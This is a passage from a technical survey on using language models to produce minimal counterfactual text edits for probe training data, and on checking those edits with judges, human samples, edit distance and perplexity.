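| Removing a behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 7.97 | 9.32 |
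| Adding a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 9.49 |
| Removing a behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 8.43 | 9.19 |

The phrases made little difference to additions but clearly improved removals. This is plausible, since an editor can add a behaviour almost anywhere but has to find every trace of it to remove it. However, GPT-5-mini rated its own edits, and both raters come from OpenAI. The full procedure also checked whether the behaviour was present before editing, so some of the gain may come from avoiding impossible requests.

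Its two prompts also have different priorities. The prompt for additions requires a small, local edit. The prompt for removals puts success first and the size of the edit last, and allows changes beyond the copied phrases wherever the behaviour persists. Probe data built only from removals would contain larger edits, all in the texts without the property.

### Some properties need larger edits

How much a good editor has to change depends heavily on the property. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of film reviews, the average edit distance was 0.133, compared with 0.136 for edits by human experts. When GPT-4o changed the topic of news articles, the distance was 0.406, about three times as large as for the reviews.

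An editor can often change a review's sentiment by replacing a handful of evaluative words and keeping the plot, actors and setting, but changing a text's topic means replacing nearly every noun. For example, one news item used by Wang, Wang and Feldhus reports that British athletics has appointed a sports psychologist for the 2008 Olympics. To turn it into business news, an editor has to replace the athletics, the psychologist and the Olympics, which leaves little except "British" and the fact of an appointment. These changes are entailed by the change of topic, so a better prompt would not avoid them. Because the resulting pairs also differ in names, places and vocabulary, a topic probe has much weaker protection against confounds than a sentiment probe.

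Wang and colleagues reran naive FIZLE with newer models and found the same contrast using another measure, the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the original and edited texts. Identical texts score 1. With Llama 3.3 70B (2024), similarity was 0.868 on film reviews and 0.707 on news. The larger edits to news also succeeded less often, flipping a BERT classifier's label in 41.6% of cases, compared with 92.4% for reviews. Qwen3-32B (2025) changed the news articles little, with a similarity of 0.864, and flipped only 16.4% of their labels.

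GPT-4o matched the experts at 0.133, which is encouraging but limited evidence. It changed about as much text as they did, but it may have changed different words.

### Repeating the edit until a model agrees

FIZLE makes one attempt per text. iFlip adds a loop, in which a classifier checks each attempt and sends failures back. If the classifier assigns the desired label, the loop stops. Otherwise, the language model receives its last attempt along with some feedback and tries again, up to five times. Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback:

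- the classifier's confidence in the label it has just assigned;
- attributions, meaning a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, from one of four standard methods;
- verbal advice, which the language model writes about its own attempt.

With Llama 3.3 70B and verbal advice, iFlip flipped the labels of 99.6% of the film reviews and 90.0% of the news articles. On an inference task, where the classifier labels how a hypothesis relates to a premise, it flipped 56.6% of the labels by editing premises and 68.0% by editing hypotheses. Across all models and tasks, Wang and colleagues report a 78.8% relative gain in label flip rate over three earlier methods, with a 4.95% loss in similarity. The loss was much larger than this average for Llama on news, where similarity fell from 0.707 with FIZLE to 0.527 with iFlip.

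On film reviews, Llama needed an average of only 0.01 extra rounds of the loop per review, so nearly all the first attempts must have succeeded. The gain over FIZLE's 92.4% therefore probably comes from differences in the initial prompt. Repetition mattered far more on inference premises, where Llama averaged 2.75 extra rounds.

The content of the feedback mattered less than one would expect. With OLMo2-7B (2024) editing premises, the loop flipped 50.8% of the labels without feedback, 58.7% when SHAP, one of the attribution methods, named the important words, and 67.2% when Wang and colleagues named words at random. Since random words helped more than SHAP's, the editor presumably benefits from being pushed to try something different. Each new attempt is another chance to cross the classifier's boundary. Stopping at the first success also matters. When the loop continued after a success,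 the rate with confidence feedback on premises fell from 66.0% to 34.0%, because later revisions undid earlier flips.

The wording of the advice affected the size of the edits. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for shorter advice, its flip rate on premises fell from 59.6% to 42.2%, while similarity rose from 0.895 to 0.922.

Repeated revision can also pad a text. One 22-word premise describes a ballerina on the toes of one foot. The first attempt was 61 words long and added a studio window and a bustling cityscape. Four more attempts moved her to a packed theatre, a park, a city stage and a beach. None of the five attempts changed the classifier's label.

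MACRO, from May 2026, moves the trial and error into training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, wanted a language model to edit a text so that its own prediction about the text would change. They sampled several edits of each text from the model and scored every edit $\tilde x$ of a text $x$:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{flip}} + w_2 R_{\text{margin}} + w_3 R_{\text{edit}}, \qquad R_{\text{edit}} = 1 - \frac{d(x,\tilde x)}{|x|}$$

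$R_{\text{flip}}$ is 1 if the model now predicts the desired label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{margin}}$ lies between 0 and 1. For a successful edit, it measures how much higher the model scores the new label than the old one, and for a failed edit, how far the old label's score has fallen. $d$ is the edit distance and $|x|$ is the length of the original text, so $R_{\text{edit}}$ is high for small edits and negative if $d$ exceeds $|x|$.

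An invented example shows how the weights affect which rewrite scores highest. Each rewrite gets 1 point if it flips the label and 0 if it doesn't, plus scores for margin and edit size. A heavy rewrite flips the label and scores 0.9 for margin and 0.4 for edit size. A light rewrite also flips it and scores 0.7 for margin and 0.8 for edit size. A near-copy doesn't flip it and scores 0.5 for margin and 0.95 for edit size. If all weights are 1, the totals are 2.3, 2.5 and 1.45, so the light rewrite scores highest. If the weight on edit size drops to 0.2, the heavy rewrite scores highest, with 1.98 to the light rewrite's 1.86.

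Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs made of the best and worst edits of each text, making the better edit more probable relative to the worse. Training excludes texts for which no sampled edit changed the prediction. If the model copied the original, the copy is automatically used as the worse edit.

Wang and colleagues trained four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families (2025), with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on topic classification in seven languages. On average, edits from the trained models changed the model's prediction 12.55% more often than edits from a step-by-step prompt, and were 3.13% more similar to the original. For the largest model, Gemma3-12B, the share of edits that changed the prediction rose from 81% to 85% on one dataset and from 75% to 79% on the other.

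Removing parts of the score confirmed the trade-off between success rate and edit size. When Qwen3-8B trained without $R_{\text{flip}}$, its success rate fell by 11.65 percentage points, because small edits scored well whether or not they worked. Without $R_{\text{edit}}$, the success rate rose, but the edits became far larger. An editor's flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of its edits.

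### What a flipped label leaves open

As with MiCE, a high flip rate for iFlip or MACRO is weak evidence that the edited text has the new value of the target property. Wang and colleagues provide useful evidence on this because they had a RoBERTa classifier judge edits made for a BERT classifier. The figures are label flip rates for Llama 3.3 70B's edits.

| Text edited | FIZLE, BERT | FIZLE, RoBERTa | iFlip with advice, BERT | iFlip with advice, RoBERTa |
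|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| News articles | 41.6% | 34.5% | 90.0% | 78.2% |
| Inference premises | 40.2% | 75.9% | 56.6% | 62.4% |
| Inference hypotheses | 53.4% | 82.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |

iFlip keeps a large lead on news. On film reviews its lead disappears, and on both inference tasks the ranking reverses. FIZLE's premises were the same texts in both cases, yet one judge found 40.2% flipped and the other 75.9%. At least one of these figures is a poor estimate of how many edits worked.

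BERT misclassified some good edits. In one example, the premise described a girl pushing a scooter over grass, and the hypothesis was "The girl is outside". iFlip had to produce a contradiction, and its first attempt moved the girl inside. This contradicts the hypothesis, but BERT labelled it neutral, so the loop rejected a correct edit and continued. A later version had the girl riding her scooter indoors, and BERT predicted that the premise implied she was outside. The flip rate counts any change of label, so this error would register as a success.

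Training new classifiers on the edits gives evidence that depends less on one judge. Wang and colleagues added the edits, with their new labels, to ordinary training data and tested the resulting classifiers on counterfactuals written by people. If the edits carry the right labels, accuracy on the human counterfactuals should rise, and for film reviews it often did. Accuracy was 50.1% without any edits and 91.3% when the added edits were human-written. With OLMo2-7B's iFlip edits, it was about 90% when attributions guided the loop, but only 71.1% with confidence feedback and 72.0% with verbal advice. All these sets of edits had flipped BERT's label in at least 96% of cases, so the flip rate did not reveal the gap. With edits by the larger Llama model, every variant reached about 91%.

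OLMo2-7B's edits of inference premises did poorly on the same test. Human edits raised accuracy from 33.4%, roughly chance for three labels, to 50.9%. With OLMo2-7B's edits, accuracy was between 27.0% and 33.0%, even though those edits had flipped between 55.8% and 66.0% of BERT's labels. Many of the edited premises probably didn't stand in the intended relation to their hypotheses. Wang and colleagues also had three people rate edits of ten news articles. The raters preferred iFlip to FIZLE by a wide margin, but they were asked how well an edit explained the classifier's decision, not what the edited article was about.

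RewardExplainer's success rates also need care, because He and colleagues count an addition as successful if the reward model's score goes up at all, and a removal as successful if it goes down. For one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3 (2024), both the addition and the removal succeeded for 48.4% of the behaviours proposed by their trained Qwen3-4B model, compared with 35.6% of those proposed by GPT-4o. An edit can fail this test because the editor made it badly or because the reward model doesn't respond to the behaviour. The test suits explaining a reward model, but someone building a probe for the behaviour should keep an edit that added it correctly, even if the edit fails the test.

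MACRO selects edits that changed the editing model's own prediction. If the same model later supplies the activations for a probe, the pairs will over-represent texts where the edit had a strong effect on that model, whether or not the target property caused it. A probe could separate these pairs very well and still have learned the shortcut behind the model's prediction.

### Model-written edits against human ones

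The comparison most relevant to probes uses CEBaB, the restaurant reviews in which crowd workers changed one aspect at a time. Gat and colleagues prompted a large language model to make the same changes, such as turning good service into bad while keeping the food, noise and ambiance fixed. They then measured how much each edit shifted a classifier's output and compared this with the shift from the human edit of the same review. The prompted edits gave close estimates and did better than the main alternative, which was to search for an existing review with the desired value and otherwise similar content. However, Gat and colleagues considered the language model too costly to call for every explanation.

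This is better evidence than a flip rate because the target is the effect of a human edit, so an exaggerated rewrite would count as an error. But it measures the classifier's output and is weak evidence about the wording. If the language model also tidied the punctuation in every review, a sentiment classifier would hardly respond and the estimates would stay accurate, but a probe trained on another model's activations could easily detect the tidier review in each pair.

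### Languages other than English

Nearly all of these results are for English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. The prompt was always in English and instructed the model to identify the important words, find replacements and substitute them. The results were evaluated with a multilingual BERT classifier.

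On inference, Llama flipped 50.9% of the labels in English but only 34.4% in Swahili. The pattern was less regular on topic classification, where it flipped 87.3% in English, 78.4% in German and 91.2% in Swahili. In the MACRO experiments, which used other models and had each model judge its own edits, no language was consistently best.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also had the models edit the English text and translate the result. This raised the flip rate in most cases, but the translated edits were 15.44% less similar to the originals on average. For Llama's topic edits in Swahili, similarity dropped from 0.779 to 0.258. The model had translated the edit but not the original, so the two differed in phrasing throughout. Using such pairs as probe data would confound the target property with machine translation. Translating both texts with the same model should reduce the problem, because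 both would then show the effects of its translation.

Four kinds of error recurred in the directly written edits:

- The model returned the original unchanged, in 6.7% of topic edits and 2.1% of inference edits on average.
- It inserted a negation that did not produce the intended label.
- It added a statement that clashed with the rest, so that a text reported an event and also said that someone had prohibited it.
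- It answered in the wrong language, usually English, most often when the target was a less widely used language such as Swahili.

A program can catch the copies and the wrong-language answers. MACRO's training reduced copies by 58% and wrong-language answers by 50%, in relative terms. Failed negations and contradictions are harder to find automatically, since the text is new, in the right language and close to the original.

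Topic edits were also less reliable than their flip rates suggested. Wang and colleagues found that the edits often changed the classifier's prediction without changing the true topic, because the model had revised too little. Llama's highest flip rate for topic edits in any of the six languages was 91.2%, in Swahili. Yet when the edits from all six languages were added to a new topic classifier's training data, labelled with their intended topics, its accuracy on Swahili fell from 78.8% to 73.7%.

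## Checking that the target property changed

Llama's Swahili edits could combine a high flip rate with poor training data because a flip rate depends on who assigns the labels. The judge is the classifier, language model or person who decides whether the target property has changed, and the label flip rate is the share of edits after which the judge assigns a different label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, compute it as

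$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(\tilde x_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of edits, $y_i$ is the correct label of the original text, and $\hat y(\tilde x_i)$ is the judge's label for the edited text. The bracket counts as 1 when the two labels differ and as 0 otherwise.

The iFlip experiments used a slightly different formula, which compares the judge's label for the edited text with its label for the original. The difference matters when the judge is inaccurate. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges in *Truth or Twist?*, had an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of only about 79% on ordinary news articles. If an editor returned every article unchanged, its flip rate with this judge would be around 20% by the formula above and 0% by iFlip's.

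### A changed prediction and a changed text

A flip rate can measure how often the model under study changes its prediction, how often an independent judge sees the new value, or how often the text really has the new value. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) gives an example where the prediction and the truth differ. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly solved a word problem about a box of sweets that ends up weighing 16 pounds. It then had to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved its own revision, it answered 26.

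The prediction changed from 16 to 26, so this edit would count towards a flip rate. But the model missed its target of 25, and neither number is the true answer.

MiCE searches for edits that change a model's prediction because that change may be all that matters for explaining the model. A probe's training label, however, describes the text, so the edited text must actually have the new value. If an edited review is still positive, the label "negative" is wrong even if every classifier predicts it. Predictions and judges' verdicts are only evidence that the text has the new value.

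A flip to any other label is also weaker evidence than a flip to the requested one. With two labels there is little difference, but the news articles in these studies have four possible topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). A judge that chose topics at random would report a 75% flip rate for any editor but find the requested topic in only 25% of the edits. Incoherent edits also raise the flip rate, because the judge must assign each one a topic. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues therefore measure validity, the share of edits that receive the requested label, which is stricter than iFlip's flip rate.

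### Choosing a judge

The results for MiCE and iFlip suggest that the classifier that guided an edit is the least informative judge of it. The editor itself, a different model or people can also judge the edit, and *Truth or Twist?* compares all three. Five Qwen and Llama models edited news articles, sentences from film reviews, and premise–hypothesis pairs from an inference task. Fifteen models then judged the edits, and 90 native English speakers labelled 45 edits for each combination of editor, editing method and dataset.

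The table gives flip rates for one editor, Qwen2.5-14B, which used the guided version of FIZLE. All judges in a column assessed the same 45 edits.

| Judge | Relation to the editor | News | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | the same model | 57.8% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | same family | 68.9% | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| BERT | independent, trained on the task | 26.7% | 86.7% | 73.3% |
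| Phi4-14B | independent, not trained on the task | 71.1% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| People | | 84.4% | 57.8% | 100% |

BERT was the best of these models at classifying ordinary news, with an F1 of 95% against 80% for Phi4-14B, but on edited news it was the furthest from the human rate. Wang and colleagues counted how often each type of judge was closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away. Independent models without training on the task were closest 2.17 times as often as they were furthest. For independent classifiers trained on the task, the ratio was 0.54. The trained classifiers had learned from ordinary articles, which may not have prepared them well for half-converted ones.

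A general-purpose model from another family is the best automatic choice in this study, but it isn't a very good one, since even the best judge differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. Every model in the table found fewer flips than people did on news and more on film reviews.

The human figures also have problems. Annotators judged that 100% of the inference edits had flipped, for all five editors and both editing methods. This is hard to believe when some of the editors have only 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described the texts as "explanations" and the study as being about simulating a model's behaviour. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

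Some edited texts have no clearly correct label. Asked to turn a report on the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson into business news, Llama3-70B wrote that Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and that his team ended a losing streak in the stock market. A DeepSeek model judging the text reasoned back and forth before choosing business, but a reader who knows baseball might well choose sports. This text shouldn't be in a probe's training data under either label.

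### When the editor checks its own work

Using the editor as judge is convenient because the model is already running, but Dehghanighobadi and colleagues show that it can go badly wrong. They had seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edit texts from six datasets and then classify their own edits. Each model classified its edits twice, once given only the edited text and once with the earlier conversation still in context, including the model's original answer and the instruction that named the requested label.

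These are some of the validity rates. Each row compares two verdicts on the same edited texts.

| Model | Task | Edited text alone | With the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | maths problems | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | maths problems | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | income from census data | 67% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes/no decisions about people | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | film reviews | 92% | 54% |

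A maths problem has the same answer regardless of the conversation it was written in. The most likely explanation for the jump from 0% to 86% is that Mistral took the requested number from the instruction instead of solving the problem, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A researcher who ran the check in the same conversation would have concluded that most of the edits worked.

In the last two rows, the conversation lowered the rate. This could happen because language-model judges tend to repeat earlier answers they can see in their context, as Hong and Roth (2026) describe in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Here the earlier answer is the old label, so repeating it makes a good edit look like a failure. The effect also depends on how the model made the edit. When Mistral had to name the parts of the maths problem that led to its answer and then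 alter only those, its validity was 74% without the conversation and 1% with it. Because the effect changes direction, no fixed correction could undo it.

A self-check should run in a fresh context that contains the edited text, the definition of the property and the possible labels, but not the original text or the requested label. This stops the model from copying the answer, though it can still repeat a misjudgement it made while editing.

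*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that when the strongest models can edit freely, their edits change their own predictions almost every time, but when the edits must be minimal, they fail in most cases. Editors for probe data must always make minimal edits, so success rates from free rewriting don't show how often they will succeed.

### What human raters find

Wu and colleagues had crowd workers relabel Polyjuice's edits for sentiment, inference and duplicate question detection (whether two questions mean the same thing). Each worker saw an original text with its label, then labelled three edits and rejected any that weren't fluent. Polyjuice had not been instructed to change the label, so the 40% to 63% of edits that kept their label were not failures. But a researcher who assumed that every noticeable change to a sentence also changes its label would have mislabelled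 them.

The relabelled edits can also be used to test automatic judges. Wu and colleagues ran publicly available classifiers on only the edits whose label had changed according to the workers. The best sentiment classifier was right on 93.8% of the originals but only 84.9% of the edits. For inference, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 72.3%, and for duplicate questions from 87.5% to 75.3%. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts therefore overstates how well it recognises successful edits.

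In some studies, the task label is supposed to stay the same. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a toxicity classifier reacts to mere mentions of a religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. They gave LaMDA, a Google language model, online comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The target property was the reference to the group, and toxicity was an off-target attribute. A flip in the toxicity label could mean that the edit had changed too much or that the classifier had the bias they were looking for, so counting flips would not have shown whether the edits worked. They used only non-toxic comments, since removing a slur can make a toxic comment harmless.

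LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment. An automatic filter required enough overlap with the original in wording and meaning, and a small classifier had to predict that the reference was gone. Three of the paper's authors then rated the best remaining version on four points:

- whether it was fluent and consistent;
- whether it still referred to the group, explicitly or implicitly;
- whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original;
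- how similar it was in meaning, from 0 to 4.

Of the 191 edits of comments about Islam, 95.7% were fluent and 96.3% kept their toxicity label, but only 71.1% no longer referred to Islam. The other 28.9% had passed a classifier meant to filter them out. For comments about transgender people, only 43.9% of edits removed the reference. Part of the difficulty is that references can be implicit. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" removes the keyword, but people rarely write "cisgender athletes" except when discussing transgender ones.

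Fryer and colleagues found that 62.3% of the Islam edits were fluent, no longer referred to Islam, kept the same label and had a similarity of at least 2. They also looked at 200 cases, across all topics, where the top-ranked edit had failed. In 105 of them, LaMDA had written a plausible alternative that was ranked lower, so many of the failures were due to the automatic ranking.

### How judge errors become label errors

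Suppose a researcher keeps only the edits that the judge accepts. Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of truly successful edits that it accepts, and specificity, $c$, is the share of failed edits that it rejects. If a share $\pi$ of all edits truly succeeded, then

$$\text{share of accepted pairs that are correct} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 edits and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

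| | 80% of edits succeed | 40% of edits succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful edits accepted | 720 | 360 |
| Failed edits accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Label flip rate | 74% | 42% |
| Accepted pairs that are correct | 97.3% | 85.7% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but the error rate among the accepted pairs is 2.7% in one and 14.3% in the other. A weak editor produces more failed edits and fewer successful ones, so failures make up a larger share of the pairs the judge accepts. Properties that are hard to edit will therefore have a higher rate of wrong labels, even after the same check.

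Wrong labels make an existing confound worse for a probe built from means, because in the earlier formula for the average difference, a failed edit contributes its side changes but none of the target property's effect. In the toy example where edits add 8 tokens, the mean difference was (1, 0.4), about 22 degrees off the target axis. If 14.3% of the pairs are failures that also add 8 tokens, the mean difference becomes (0.857, 0.4), which is 25 degrees off. If half the pairs are failures, it is 39 degrees off.

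### Errors that the editor and the judge share

The calculation assumes that the judge rejects 90% of this particular editor's failures. That is optimistic if the editor and the judge make similar mistakes. For example, if both treat a baseball report with a few mentions of the stock market as business news, the editor will produce many such reports and the judge will accept them.

Suppose specificity on the editor's own failures is 50% instead of 90%, and 40% of 1,000 edits succeed. The judge now accepts 360 successes and 300 failures, so only 54.5% of the accepted pairs are correct. The flip rate rises from 42% to 66%, so someone comparing judges by flip rate would choose the worse one.

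Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

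Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The study did not test counterfactual edits, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

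Adding a second judge helps much less if the two judges tend to make the same errors. Suppose 40% of edits succeed and each judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity. If we keep only the edits that one judge accepts, 85.7% of the kept pairs are correct. Requiring both judges to accept raises this to 98.2% if their errors are independent, but only to 90.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56 on both successful and failed edits.

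Pairing a strong model with a small open one reduces the overlap in their errors; Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of only 0.07 for such pairs. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of six strong and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models from different companies. Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between language-model judges and decision models, a separate class of systems.

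### Estimating the remaining error from a human sample

Adding more automatic judges can't measure an error that they all make, so people have to label some of the pairs. The most direct method is to have them label a random sample of the accepted pairs. If 28 out of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. If 5 are wrong, the interval is about 1% to 6%. Even if none are wrong, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

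Sampling only accepted pairs reveals nothing about good edits that the judge threw away. If it tends to reject subtle successes, the remaining pairs will over-represent blatant ones, and a probe trained on them may miss the property when the wording is mild. A random sample of all the edits, accepted and rejected, gives estimates of both sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these two estimates to correct the judge's overall rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the notation used here, with $\hat p$ for the label flip rate, it is

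$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat p + \hat c - 1}{\hat s + \hat c - 1}$$

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a flip rate of 42% gives (0.42 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.4, the true success rate. But the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity on the editor's own output. If the judge's specificity on this editor's failures is really 50%, the flip rate is 66%, and a researcher who still assumed 90% would calculate a success rate of 70% instead of 40%.

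Both Kim and colleagues and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warn against applying one model's error rates to another without justification. For probe data, it makes sense to estimate error rates separately for each editor and each direction of editing, since a judge may miss more failures when the editor was asked to make a text negative than when it was asked to make it positive. The correction becomes unstable as the judge's sensitivity and specificity approach the level of guessing, because its denominator is then close to zero.

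The human-labelled sample needn't be large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and accepts 30% of a very large test set. About 200 human-labelled examples then give a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They suggest starting with around 10 examples of each true label, then choosing the rest so that more of the labels go towards estimating whichever error rate is less certain.

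The correction adjusts the rate but doesn't identify the bad pairs. A researcher who learns that 60 of 420 accepted pairs are probably wrong still has to read all 420, find a better judge or accept the noise.

The raters need the same precautions as a model judge. They should see the definition of the target property but not the requested label, and they should be able to answer "unsure". Fryer and colleagues treated a majority of "unsure" ratings as a "no". That rule suits probe data too, because a text that leaves careful readers unsure has no clear label for a probe to learn from.

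## Limits on edit distance and fluency

An edited text can fit its new label and still make a poor counterfactual pair with the original. For example, an editor asked to make a review negative could discard it and write a new one. Careful raters would label the result negative, but it would differ from the original in nearly everything else. Researchers therefore limit how much of a text an edit may change. They also limit how unnatural the result may be, because small edits easily leave broken sentences. Both limits are easy to apply to thousands of pairs, but an edit that meets one often fails the other.

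### Counting changed words

The usual measure of an edit's size is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. At the token level, each operation affects a whole word or token instead of a character. A program finds the distance by filling in a table. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ words of the original and the first $j$ words of the edit, then

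$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current words match and 1 if they don't. The three options are to delete a word, to insert one, and to keep or substitute one. The table starts from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, and its last cell holds the distance.

Changing "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids" takes one word insertion, so the edit distance is 1. For MiCE, Ross and colleagues divided the distance by the number of words in the original, which gives 1/5 = 0.20 here. The reverse edit deletes one word out of six, which gives 0.17. A limit of 0.18 would therefore accept the deletion and reject the insertion. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives 0.17 both ways, which suits probe data better if the edits run in both directions. It also keeps the result at or below 1, whereas dividing by the original's length can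 give more than 1. For example, iFlip padded a 22-word premise to 61 words, which takes at least 39 insertions and gives at least 1.77.

Average edit distance also depends on which edits are included. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report distance only for edits that received the requested label, so an editor that succeeds only on easy texts can have a low average. For probe data, the relevant average is over the pairs that enter the training set.

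Levenshtein distance gives every word the same weight. If an editor makes "It is great for kids" more formal by replacing "kids" with "minors", the distance is again 0.20, but the sentence now also sounds like legal language. A harmless change can score much higher. Turning "On Sundays the café is quiet" into "The café is quiet on Sundays" takes two deletions and two insertions, which is a distance of 0.67 for a six-word original, but hardly changes the meaning.

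### Comparing grammar and meaning

Syntactic tree distance compares the grammatical structure of two sentences. A parser turns each sentence into a tree by dividing it into phrases and the phrases into words. Madaan and colleagues count the minimum number of transformations needed to turn the edited text's tree into the original's. In the Polyjuice experiments, Wu and colleagues measured average distances of 2.13 for Polyjuice, 6.35 for plain GPT-2, and 1.32 for RoBERTa, which only replaced individual words.

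Tree distance can reveal when an editor restructures sentences it should only reword, but it captures little about their content. For example, replacing "great" with "terrible" leaves the structure intact, so a version of the measure that ignores words gives a distance of zero.

To compare meaning, researchers use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained encoder computes for whole texts. *iFlip* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between the embeddings $e(x)$ and $e(\tilde x)$ of the original and the edit:

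$$\text{SS}(x,\tilde x)=\frac{e(x)^{\top}e(\tilde x)}{\lVert e(x)\rVert\,\lVert e(\tilde x)\rVert}$$

The target property is usually part of the text's meaning, so a minimum similarity in meaning can rule out successful edits. As an invented example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for topic and one for sentiment. The original is (3, 1), and a successful edit reverses only the sentiment, giving (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.80. A failed edit that only softens the praise might give (3, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.99. A minimum of 0.9 would accept the failed edit and reject the successful one.

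Embedding similarity can miss off-target changes. The encoders it relies on are trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so corrected typos or tidier punctuation may barely lower the score, even if they occur in every pair. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) uses embedding similarity to measure whether an edit preserved the content, but cautions that this measure is not a complete evaluation on its own.

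### What perplexity depends on

Perplexity is the standard automatic stand-in for fluency. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity combines these into one number:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i\mid z_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $z_i$ is the $i$-th token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has higher perplexity.

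Because perplexity averages over tokens, one odd word raises it a lot in a short text and very little in a long one. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.001 and all the others 0.1. The perplexity is 25.1 for a five-token sentence and 10.2 for a 200-token review, so a limit of 15 would reject the sentence and accept the review.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity, that repeated passages lower it, and that punctuation can change it considerably. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports an extreme case in which the perplexity of a short, meaningful Chinese sentence fell from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words preceded it.

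Repetition can also make perplexity misleading. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama-3.1-8B to score texts written by models whose activations the experimenters had altered. The perplexities did not match the texts' coherence. Once a text has repeated a token 20 times, another repetition is easy to predict, so the perplexity is low even though the text is useless.

Topic also affects perplexity, because rare names and technical terms have low probabilities even in good prose. If the target property is topic, a perplexity limit will remove more edits into specialised topics than into everyday ones. If the target property is formality, the limit may remove good informal versions because they contain slang.

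The results also change with the scoring model. CEval and iFlip use GPT-2, while *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses GPT-J, a larger model. Models differ in their training texts and in how they split words into tokens, so a limit chosen with one does not carry over to another.

Fluency scores need particular care when the scoring model resembles the editor. For MiCE, Ross and colleagues measured fluency by masking each token in turn and averaging how badly a T5 model predicted it. They divided the edited text's average by the original's and aimed for a ratio of 1. On film reviews, the full method scored 0.981, while the versions with random masking or without editor training made larger edits and scored 0.958 and 0.960. On newsgroup posts, the full method scored 0.968 and the other two scored 0.928 and 0.938. All of these ratios are below 1, so the edits were on average more predictable than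 the originals, probably because the editor was also a T5 model of the same size.

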